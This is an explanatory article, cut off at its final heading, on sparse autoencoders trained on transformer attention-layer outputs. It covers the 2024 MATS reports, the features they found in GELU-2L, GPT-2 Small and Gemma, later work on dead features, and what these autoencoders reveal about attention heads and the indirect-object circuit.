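# Sparse autoencoders on attention-layer outputs: the 2024 MATS reports and how they held up

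## How a sparse autoencoder is applied to an attention layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it activates on a given text, is called a feature. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. The raw numbers inside a language model are nearly unreadable, but many features match something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script.

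In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated the method on the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer of a very small language model. An MLP layer processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The researchers thought similar methods might work on attention layers, which move information between tokens, but knew of no clear example. In January 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported one.

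Kissane and Krzyzanowski did the project as a two-week sprint in the training phase of Nanda's stream at MATS, a research programme that connects people new to AI alignment with mentors. The sprint helped decide who could stay on for the main research phase. Nanda, whom MATS's *AI Interpretability* page lists as leader of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, suggested the idea, and he and Conmy advised. The plan was to follow Anthropic's method but apply it to a different layer. They tested it on GELU-2L, a two-layer language model that Nanda had built for interpretability work. The fullest account of the method is a workshop paper from that summer, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which added a fifth author, Joseph Bloom, and larger models.

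### What an attention layer computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each input token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so only attention layers can move information from an earlier token to a later one.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. GELU-2L has eight per layer. Fix the current token and take one head, h. For each token s up to and including the current one, the head multiplies the residual stream at s by a matrix, which gives a value vector v_hs. This is the content available for copying from that position. Separately, the head computes its attention pattern, a set of weights A_hs that are never negative and add up to one, and that fix how much it reads from each token. The head's z vector is the weighted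 sum:

z_h = Σ_s A_hs v_hs

Each z vector in GELU-2L has 64 entries. The layer concatenates its eight z vectors into one 512-entry vector, z_cat, multiplies z_cat by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token.

Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. This makes it hard to study an attention layer one head at a time, the way earlier researchers studied MLP layers one neuron at a time. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most text, so few are active at once and they seldom interfere.

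Heads may have a second problem. Under the hypothesis of attention head superposition, the model spreads a single behaviour across several heads, so studying one head alone will not reveal it. Anthropic researchers later tried to work around the original heads by training a wide layer of many simple heads to imitate an existing attention layer, as they describe in an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers ran into training difficulties that they could not resolve.

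### The autoencoder, step by step

The SAE takes z_cat as its input and first computes a strength for every feature i:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (z_cat − b) + c_i)

Here w_i is a learned vector that detects the feature, b and c_i are learned biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This half is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the input by adding up feature directions d_i, each in proportion to its strength:

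ẑ_cat = Σ_i f_i d_i + b

For GELU-2L the dictionary had 16,384 directions for a vector of 512 numbers, 32 times as many. With so many directions to spare, any z_cat has endless possible decompositions, and the training loss has to favour a sparse one. For each token the loss is

‖z_cat − ẑ_cat‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

averaged over the data. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of feature strength, and λ sets the price. A count of active features would be a more direct penalty, but gradient descent cannot use it, because a slightly weaker feature still counts as one feature. The directions d_i all have length one. Without that constraint, training could halve every f_i and double every d_i, and so lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

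Bricken and colleagues chose a simple sparse autoencoder over more powerful algorithms for finding sparse decompositions, partly because it handles very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. An encoder with one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers.

Some features stop firing during training. Anthropic periodically reset these dead features towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Kissane and Krzyzanowski used a cruder version in the sprint. At four points in training, they gave new random weights to features that fired less than about once in ten million tokens. They trained overnight on a single GPU, using two billion tokens, of which 80% were web text and 20% were code.

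A trained SAE gives an exact identity, provided that one keeps track of what it missed:

z_cat = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε

The error term ε is the part of the activation that the features and the bias do not reconstruct. An experimenter can leave ε in place, remove one feature, and attribute the change in the model's output to that feature alone. These experiments are a check on the method because the SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the model use them.

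Two choices in this set-up are specific to attention. First, the SAE is trained on the joined z vectors, z_cat, rather than on the layer's final output, W_O z_cat. Because a linear map connects the two, Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features in either place, though the match need not be perfect, since W_O stretches some directions more than others and so changes how much each reconstruction error adds to the loss. Using z_cat let them tell which head each number came from, because the first 64 numbers come from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on, whereas W_O mixes them all together. Second, they trained one SAE on the whole joined vector rather than a separate one for each head, so that the dictionary could include features spread over several heads.

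### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token. For the GELU-2L SAE it was about 12, out of 16,384. A low L0 is worth little if the reconstruction is poor, so researchers also insert the SAE into the running model, let ẑ_cat replace z_cat, and measure the damage to next-token prediction. The usual score is loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with layer zeroed − normal loss)

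Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.00, zeroing the attention layer raises it to 4.00, and inserting the SAE raises it to 3.13. The SAE then does 0.13 of damage against a maximum of 1.00, and its loss recovered is 87%. (The three losses are invented, but 87% is the score that the GELU-2L SAE achieved.)

Zeroing is a lenient baseline. Later parts of the model were never trained on an all-zero attention output, so zeroing raises the loss by more than the missing information alone would, which inflates the score's denominator. If replacing the layer's output with its average raised the loss only to 3.50, the same SAE would score 74% against that baseline. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may be too harsh on the model, but kept it so that readers could compare their results with Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues, who reported 79% for their main MLP dictionary, also warn that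 an ablated layer may be an especially bad baseline and treat such percentages as overestimates.

The score is also a poor way to compare SAEs on different parts of a model. Zeroing the whole residual stream makes the model's predictions much worse. If that raised the loss from 3.00 to 11.00, an SAE on the residual stream that raised it to 3.40 would score 95%, even though it increased the loss three times as much as the attention SAE above. Kissane and colleagues therefore advise recording the raw losses as well.

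### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

The encoder is linear up to the ReLU, and this makes it possible to split a feature's activation into parts. Cut the detecting vector w_i into eight slices, one per head, and leave out the biases. Then

w_i · z_cat = w_i1 · z_1 + w_i2 · z_2 + … + w_i8 · z_8

and each term is the contribution of one head. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution (DFA) by head. Each z_h is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, so the split can go further:

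w_ih · z_h = Σ_s A_hs (w_ih · v_hs)

Each term on the right is the contribution of one earlier token through one head, and summing these over heads gives DFA by source token. Because ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, the terms and the biases add up exactly to the feature's activation whenever it fires. An MLP layer's output cannot be split among its inputs this simply, because a nonlinear function stands between them. DFA takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows which tokens supplied the content but not why the head attended to them. A recursive form of DFA applies the same split to earlier attention layers.

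A second technique, weight-based head attribution, needs no text at all. It uses the decoder direction d_i, again cut into one slice per head, and compares the lengths of the slices:

share of head k = ‖d_ik‖ / Σ_h ‖d_ih‖

In a layer with two heads, a feature direction of length one might have slices of lengths 0.96 and 0.28. The lengths add up to 1.24, so the heads' shares are 77% and 23%. The squared lengths add up to one and would give shares of 92% and 8%, which is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

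Kissane and colleagues present the share as a proxy for how strongly a head writes the feature, and it is handy for sorting thousands of features quickly. It can disagree with DFA. For a feature that fires in questions beginning with "Which", DFA pointed to head 1.5 as important and the decoder weights did not, and the team had no explanation. (Head 1.5 is head 5 of layer 1; the numbering starts at zero, so layer 1 is the second and last layer of GELU-2L.)

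### The "board" feature

Kissane and Krzyzanowski took a quick look at a random sample of features and judged most of them readable. They then examined a few closely, and studied "'board' is next by induction" in the most detail. Induction means predicting that the current token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", this feature fires on the second "black".

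Three things on the feature's summary page suggested the label. Its top examples were repeated tokens, the output token it boosted most was "board", and its decoder slice for head 1.6, a known induction head, was large. Because a summary page is weak evidence, the two researchers tested the label against two alternatives. To check whether the feature detects induction in general, they fed the model random repeated text, and the feature fired only where "board" was the next token to be repeated. To check whether it fires whenever the model predicts "board" for any reason, they wrote a sentence about a student running fingernails down a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token. The feature did not fire until they put "chalkboard" earlier in the same sentence.

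They also wrote a simple program to flag cases of "board" induction and compared its output with the feature's activations over a million tokens. The correlation was only 0.50. Bricken and colleagues had found 0.74 in a similar automatic test of their Arabic-script feature. Arabic script is much easier for a program to recognise, so the gap alone means little, but a correlation of 0.50 still reflects considerable disagreement that needs explaining.

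Part of the disagreement comes from 68 cases where the program raised a flag but the feature did not fire. Kissane and Krzyzanowski read them all. Each technically fitted the pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token. The error in these cases seems to be in the program rather than the feature.

The feature's false positives are harder to excuse. Its strong firings are nearly always on "board" induction, but its weak ones often aren't. Kissane and colleagues offer three mundane explanations. First, the program misses loose forms of induction, and the team found examples when they read through false positives of medium strength. Second, the dictionary has about 16,000 entries for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so features without their own entry may show up as weak mixtures of those that have one. Third,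 if the model does use superposition, some interference at low strength is to be expected. The last two explanations are plausible, but the team reports no separate test of either. Most of the feature's total activation comes from true cases, so the label describes what the feature mostly does, though the team only partly explained the weak firings.

There is better evidence for how the feature affects the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues removed the feature wherever it fired across ten million tokens and measured the increase in loss. Of the total increase, 82% came from predictions where the correct next token was "board". The feature can affect the output directly or through the MLP layer that follows, and when the team cut each route separately, the direct route mattered more.

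DFA attributes 94% of the feature's variance to head 1.6, measured as that head's sum of squared contributions divided by the sum for all heads. Within head 1.6, most of the contribution comes from earlier "board" tokens, and their share exceeds 99.9% for activations above 5. So the head attends to the previous "board" and copies it forward.

Head 1.6 has to attend to the right token, and DFA can't show how it does this because it holds the attention pattern fixed. To study this step, the team took a text in which "mother" came just before "board" and appeared again later. They changed the first "mother" to "chalk", which removes the reason to predict "board" after the second "mother". By swapping activations between the two versions, they found that the feature depends on head 0.2, which is in the layer below and attends to the previous token. This fits the standard account of induction,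 in which head 0.2 adds information at "board" that the previous token was "mother", and head 1.6 uses that information to attend from the second "mother" to "board".

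## The features found in small models, and what happened at larger scale

The SAE trained on GELU-2L had an L0 of about 12 and a loss recovered of 87%. Neither figure measures whether a person can interpret its 16,384 features, so Kissane and Krzyzanowski looked at the first 50, which amount to a random sample because the numbering is arbitrary. Twelve were dead, matching the 24% for the whole dictionary. The researchers judged 82% of the other 38 interpretable, or about 31 features.

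The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 82% figure is roughly 67% to 91%. That figure also excludes dead features; with them included, about 31 of 50 entries (62%) were readable.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski rated their own SAE, and the workshop paper's ratings also came from its authors. Kissane and colleagues write that, for each feature, a rater looked at the 20 texts on which it fired most strongly, at random texts on which it fired more weakly, and at the output tokens it boosted. The standard was fairly high, since a feature typically had to show a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and in the weaker ones too. They rated 83% of a random sample of 30 live features from the two-layer model interpretable. The team still expected some mistakes, since a rater can see a pattern that isn't there or miss one that is too abstract.

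### Feature families and the search for induction

Many of the interpretable features belong to families. Induction features each predict the repeat of a particular token, such as "board". Local context features stay active for a short stretch with a clear end. One fires in questions that begin with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. High-level context features, such as one for texts about pets, can stay active for nearly a whole text.

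All three families carry information forward from earlier tokens, as one would expect of an attention layer. When the pets feature fires strongly, for example, DFA attributes over 90% of the variance to earlier words such as "dog" and "canine". Kissane and colleagues knew of no induction features from SAEs on MLP layers, and suspected that induction features are unique to attention.

Krzyzanowski then searched for the rest of the induction family automatically. He used the decoder weights to select the 586 features for which head 1.6, the induction head behind "board", had a share of at least 60%. To test each feature, he took 200 texts containing its most boosted token, B, and looked at the token A just before it. An induction feature should not fire on A the first time the pair AB appears, but should fire on A when the pair appears again. Of the 586 candidates, 450 did this more than 60%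 of the time. Among 500 control features for which head 1.6 had a share below 10%, only 3 did.

That is 77% against 0.6%, so the decoder weights are a good guide to which features do induction. When the researchers replaced head 1.6's output with its average, 443 of the 450 features stopped firing, which supports this conclusion. The total number of induction features is less certain, because the 60% pass mark is lenient and the search ignored features written mainly by other heads, even though head 1.4 also does some induction. The team called the search a crude proof of concept.

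The 586 candidates make up about 5% of the live features. If the model has one induction feature for every token in its vocabulary, these features alone would need about 50,000 dictionary entries, three times as many as the SAE has. Ten such families would need half a million entries for a single layer. Kissane and Krzyzanowski warned that larger models might therefore require impractically wide SAEs.

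### All twelve layers of GPT-2 Small

The next model was GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. The team changed little in the training method, apart from adopting Anthropic's scheme for resetting dead features and warming up the learning rate again after each reset. Most of the dictionaries had 24,576 entries, and those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many. Each SAE took one night on one GPU. Kissane and colleagues report these results, with 30 live features rated per layer:

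| Model and layer | Judged interpretable | Loss recovered | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 87% | 78% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 97% | 90% | 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 77% | 84% | 15 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 97% | 88% | 15 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 80% | 85% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 77% | 82% | 19 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 70% | 83% | 19 |
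| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 60% | 76% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 77% | 83% | 21 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 80% | 85% | 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 63% | 89% | 8 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 66% | 75% | 90 |

The estimate for any one layer is imprecise, with an interval of 41% to 77% for layer 8. Across all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, raters could interpret 288 of 360 features, or 80%, with an interval of about 76% to 84%. The share fell from 89% in the first six layers (160 of 180) to 71% in the last six (128 of 180), a gap too large to attribute to sampling error. Either the later SAEs are worse or the later features are more abstract and harder to recognise from example texts, but the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

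The three families from the two-layer model turned up again. In layer 6, the automated search selected 158 candidate induction features, of which 117 passed the behavioural test, while none of the controls did. The team also came across families that they had not seen in the smaller model:

- Successor features predict the next item in a sequence. One in layer 9 fires on "16" and boosts "17", and its decoder weights point to head 9.1, which earlier researchers had identified as a successor head.
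- Duplicate-token features fire when a token appears for the second time. DFA traces them to the earlier copy of the token itself, whereas it traces an induction feature to the token after the earlier copy.
- Name-mover features boost a name that has already appeared in the text. They were fairly common among the features that the team sampled from the later layers.
- Suppression features lower the probability of a token that has already appeared. The main contributor to the example in layer 10 is head 10.7, already known for this behaviour.
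- An n-gram feature in layer 9 completes a stock phrase, predicting "half" after "two and a".

Reassuringly, an unsupervised method produced features that match heads known from other research. But the researchers thought familiar families were probably overrepresented in their account, because knowing this literature made those families easier to spot. The n-gram feature is an exception, since the team knew of no earlier work that attributed its task to attention heads. Completing "two and a" seems to require checking that the current words are "and a" and that a number came before them, which the team would have expected an MLP layer to do.

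### From GPT-2 Small to models with billions of parameters

The team got these results with little adjustment, which left them optimistic about much larger models. In their own first test, Joseph Bloom trained an SAE on one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the results were less encouraging. An average of 90 features fired per token, more than four times as many as in any layer of GPT-2 Small. Using more features should make reconstruction easier, but the SAE recovered only 75% of the loss.

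The fall in readability to 66% is weaker evidence, because it comes from 20 features out of 30 and its interval runs from 47% to 83%. The comparison is also imperfect because Bloom used a different training loss, did not reset dead features, and kept the dictionary at 16,384 entries, fewer than for GPT-2 Small. A larger model may also need more active features per token. Results from one SAE on one layer can't separate the effect of model size from that of the training choices.

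Better-resourced groups soon moved to larger models. Kissane and colleagues report that Senthooran Rajamanoharan's group built on an early draft of their work and trained attention SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The group used Gated SAEs, a 2024 design in which one part of the encoder determines whether a feature fires and another determines how strongly.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the SAEs that Google DeepMind released later that year for every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Its attention SAEs follow the 2024 recipe in using the joined z vectors of all heads, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the smaller model and 16,000 and 131,000 for the larger. They differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and any strength below it becomes zero. The training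 loss penalises the number of active features rather than their total strength, using an approximate gradient for the threshold.

Lieberum and colleagues inserted each SAE into the running model and measured how much the loss rose. Attention SAEs raised it less than residual stream SAEs did, but that doesn't make them better SAEs. A single attention layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect on the loss. When the researchers instead measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE failed to reconstruct, the results were roughly equal for attention layers, MLP layers and the residual stream.

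Attention SAEs scaled to a 9-billion-parameter model, but the work could no longer be done overnight on one GPU. The full suite, which also covers MLP layers and the residual stream, required more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues rely on earlier tests of this SAE design to judge how readable its features are, so they report no new percentage to compare with the 80% for GPT-2 Small.

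### Dead features and the low rank of attention outputs

Larger dictionaries made dead features a more serious problem. The evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from Llama Scope, an open suite of SAEs for it. Unlike Gemma Scope, this suite has attention SAEs that take the layer's final output, W_O z_cat, as their input. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a paper first posted in 2025, found many more dead features in these SAEs than in those for the residual stream. They then trained SAEs of their own to check. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, the dead shares were:

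| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 76% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 55% | 8% |
| 23 | 57% | 0.09% |

The share of dead features also depends on sparsity and dictionary size. For the attention output of layer 15, it ranged from 15% with 16,384 features and an L0 of 128 to 87% with 65,536 features and an L0 of 32.

Wang and colleagues link the dead features to the shape of the data. Although an attention output in this model is a vector of 4,096 numbers, most of its variation lies in fewer directions. They measure this with the effective rank. Collect the activations for many tokens in a matrix, subtract the average, and compute the singular values σ_1, σ_2, and so on, which measure how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Turn them into shares that add up to one, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

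p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

The effective rank is 2 if two directions have equal singular values, and about 1.4 if one has 90% of the total and the other has 10%.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues recovered 99% of the loss using 39% of the directions in the attention output, but needed more than 95% at the other two sites. In two tests on Qwen3 models, however, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output. Low effective rank also occurs in small models. The attention output in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small has an effective rank of 515 out of 768, or 67%.

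Much of the compression comes from the output matrix W_O, which shrinks some of the directions in which the z vectors vary. The shares of dead features given above may therefore overstate the problem for SAEs trained on z vectors. The shrinking also gives a reason to doubt the 2024 expectation that SAEs would find the same features in the z vectors as in the final output. An SAE trained on z vectors may devote features to the directions that W_O shrinks, while one trained on the final output is less likely to. The two dictionaries would therefore probably share the features that write strongly to the residual stream and differ in the rest. Some z features may have little effect on the model. These are inferences from the geometry, and a direct comparison of the two dictionaries would have to confirm them.

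Low rank can cause some features never to fire because of how SAEs are initialized. An SAE's initial directions are random, so they spread evenly over the space, including the parts where the data barely vary. Wang and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token and set the others to zero. A feature that points mostly where the data barely vary will seldom be among the strongest. If it never fires, it receives no gradient, so training can't turn it towards a more useful direction.

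As a remedy, they find the 768 directions in which the attention output varies most and project the SAE's random starting directions onto the space these span. In an SAE with 32,768 features, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made the results worse.

However, reviving half the dictionary lowered the reconstruction error by only 5%. The revived features did not make the dictionary harder to interpret. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 features from the SAE with the new starting directions showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from the ordinary SAE. Both shares are lower than the 80% for GPT-2 Small, but the raters and scoring rules were different.

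The largest test used a dictionary of about a million features for Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary training, 87% of them were dead, and the new starting directions alone still left many dead. The share fell below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also switched to SparseAdam, a version of the standard optimiser that doesn't change a feature's settings while the feature is inactive. The ordinary version keeps updating a running average of past gradients, which can misdirect a feature's updates when it finally fires. The starting directions also helped little when training began with many active features per token and reduced the number gradually. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between low rank and dead features but say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

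A paper from May 2026 blames a different property of the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the fact that some activations have a large average that barely changes from token to token. Write x for the activation, μ for its average and w for the direction that detects a feature. Before any training, the feature's input is

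w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If μ is large and w points away from it, the sum is always negative and the feature never fires. Features that point towards μ fire on almost every token and keep other features out of the top K. The severity depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each entry of x. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features unable to fire at initialization, and 0.89 with the share that never made the top K at initialization. Setting the SAE's bias to the centre of the data before training remedies this. In ESM3, a protein model, it cut the share of features that were dead at initialization from 83% to almost zero.

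The two explanations are compatible. Simon and colleagues treat low rank as a separate cause. In one model, the genomic model Evo1, they found that 73% of features were still dead at the start of training after centring, because 4 of 4,096 directions contained 99% of the variance. But they studied the residual stream rather than attention outputs, and their worst cases were biology and vision models. They could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. A large average may still contribute to the dead features in attention SAEs. Wang and colleagues started their SAE biases at zero, which leaves any such average in place. Projecting the starting directions could have removed part of its effect along with the effect of low rank. Centring the attention outputs while keeping random starting directions would show how much each cause contributes.

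## Whether the features explain how the model computes its answers

A feature can be readable even if the model makes little use of it. So in the months after the January report, the MATS team applied their SAEs to questions whose answers they could check by other means. They looked at what individual attention heads do, and at how GPT-2 Small solves a task that other researchers had studied in detail.

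### What individual heads do

The January report included some early evidence that head 1.6, the induction head of the two-layer model, also supports features that predict punctuation, underscores and variable names in code. Kissane and Krzyzanowski confirmed that three such features failed their induction test, then replaced the head's output with its average. On the tokens where these features fire, the loss rose by 0.11 to 0.51, compared with at most 0.04 for a control head. They concluded that head 1.6 is polysemantic. But code often repeats variable names, so part of the extra loss may come from losing induction.

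Krzyzanowski then surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, he took the ten features with the highest weight-based attribution to it and looked for a common theme. In 14 heads, all ten features were related. One of these, head 8.1, attends to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Another 8 heads had a single theme with one or two exceptions, and 4 had exactly two themes. The other 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

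The survey recovered several heads whose roles earlier researchers had established, and Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads those were. Still, ten related features are only weak evidence that a head has a single purpose. Each layer's dictionary has tens of thousands of features, and the ranking favours whatever the head does most prominently, so a second role could easily appear further down the list. It also favours features that one head writes almost alone, which hides work that heads do together.

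The 90% figure is also uncertain because it depends on how broadly one defines a theme. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the team concedes that one could instead call it a general "context" head.

In *HeadVis*, Anthropic researchers Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. It also works on sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features each time, so a list of its features would suggest that it does several jobs. Yet the head's weights map many of these features close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head does one thing, which is to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully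 convinced. They are more confident that another head is polysemantic. That head attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one.

The MATS team tested the survey's conclusion about one head in GPT-2 Small, head 10.2, without using SAEs. The head's top features suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. The team wrote artificial examples of each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and head 10.2 mattered most for both tasks. The results were messier when the team tried to confirm other heads' roles on ordinary web text, often because its first descriptions of those roles were too broad.

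The survey's best result concerns two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which had looked redundant. Head 5.1's features fired mostly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, whereas one matching token was enough for head 5.5's features. To test this difference, the team used random repeated text and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the matching stretch reached two tokens, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

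The team then took real passages with long matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token in the earlier copy, leaving a match of one token. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors had already described long-prefix induction in a two-layer model, where both heads did it. Kissane and Krzyzanowski did not know of that work. The SAEs led the team to suspect a specific difference between two heads, and the evidence for it does not depend on the SAEs being right.

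### The indirect object task

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to finish a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. After "When John and Mary reached the park, John threw the ball to", the right answer is "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang's research group worked out which heads of GPT-2 Small do this. At the second "John", duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

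Part of the information identifies the repeated name. Another part, the "positional signal", somehow indicates where that name first appeared. Wang's group showed that this signal was important but did not establish what it encodes.

Kissane and colleagues first checked whether their SAEs preserved the task. They inserted one SAE at a time and measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference hardly changed in layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In the last layers it rose, but the model's predictions as a whole moved far from normal. The team suspects that these SAEs miss the features of heads that normally suppress the copied name.

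The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 to 11, so the SAEs failed for the whole second half of the circuit, and the team could not trace it from end to end. Loss recovered did not predict which SAEs would fail. The SAE for layer 0 failed despite scoring 99%, while the one for layer 1 passed with 78%. The late SAEs may have failed because late layers need a separate feature for each name, whereas middle layers need general features such as "this token is a repeat". Any one name is rare in the training text, so its feature is hard to learn.

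The induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, where the SAEs worked. At the second "John", the team split the layer 5 output into features plus the error term and removed one feature at a time. Hundreds of features fired at least once, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. Two mattered when the repeated name had first appeared before the word "and", as in the example above. The third mattered when it had appeared after "and", as in "When Mary and John reached the park, John threw". Judging by the decoder weights, all three come mainly from head 5.5. Its attention pattern would look like plain induction in either case, so a researcher studying only heads would have had trouble telling the two signals apart.

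This suggested that the positional signal records which side of "and" the name was on. Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without SAEs. They ran the model on an altered prompt, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. In one version they replaced every name and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions, but left the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. In another version they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

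If the signal recorded only whether the name came first or second, it should have survived the change to "alongside". The stronger claim that only the position relative to "and" matters is slightly too strong. Across six replacement words, the model kept between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". The model may be tracking something closer to "one of a joined pair" than the word itself. Even so, the SAEs led the team to a detail that researchers had missed in two years of work on this circuit, and the main evidence for it does not depend on the SAEs.

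### Tracing a feature back through the model

The IOI study examined one layer at a time. To follow information through several layers, the team extended direct feature attribution (DFA) into a recursive version:

1. Use DFA to find the earlier token that contributes most to a feature.
2. Write the residual stream at that token as a sum of features, using SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream, and find the features that the attention layer copied.
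3. Split each of these into contributions from the token embeddings and from every earlier attention and MLP layer.
4. Split an attention layer's contribution into its own SAE features, choose one, and start again.

All of this is linear if one holds fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input. The trace stops at MLP layers because they are nonlinear, so their output can't be split exactly into contributions from each input.

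One of the team's own examples shows why this limit is serious. In "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", they started from a feature that predicts words such as "he" and "his", then traced it to the token "is" and from there to a layer 2 feature that fires just after "Dave". This path makes sense, but it was only part of the computation. At one step the SAE's error term was larger than any feature, and at the next most of the contribution came from an MLP layer.

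In June 2024, the team thought the SAEs had given them new insights into circuits that people had already studied by hand, but called the SAEs "unreliable and far from a silver bullet". They advised anyone starting a circuit analysis to check first whether the SAE destroys information needed for the task.

### A comparison with supervised features

The failures on IOI could have come from these particular SAEs or from the method. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, approached the problem by building features for the task with full knowledge of what it involves. They described each prompt by its indirect object (IO), its subject, and which of the two comes first. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" at some point in the circuit is then a difference of averages:

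u(IO = Mary) = average activation when IO = Mary − average activation over all prompts

Adding the three relevant features to the overall average approximates the activation for any prompt. These supervised features worked well enough to serve as a standard for judging SAEs.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whether the model could still do the task with only the SAE's reconstruction, and whether it lost the ability when they removed the reconstruction. Ordinary SAEs did poorly on both tests when trained on web text, but did well when trained on IOI prompts.

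Editing was harder. The researchers tried to change one attribute, such as the indirect object, by removing one feature and adding another. They counted an edit as successful if it led the model to the same prediction as inserting the activation from a prompt with that change. Even the IOI-trained SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised features, and the web-trained ones were worse still. Two newer designs, Gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised features when trained on IOI prompts.

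SAEs can find features that control the model's behavior on this task. But the good results came from SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, whereas much of the appeal of the 2024 dictionaries was that one general SAE per layer might work for any question. The comparison also covers only tasks simple enough for people to list the relevant attributes in advance.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

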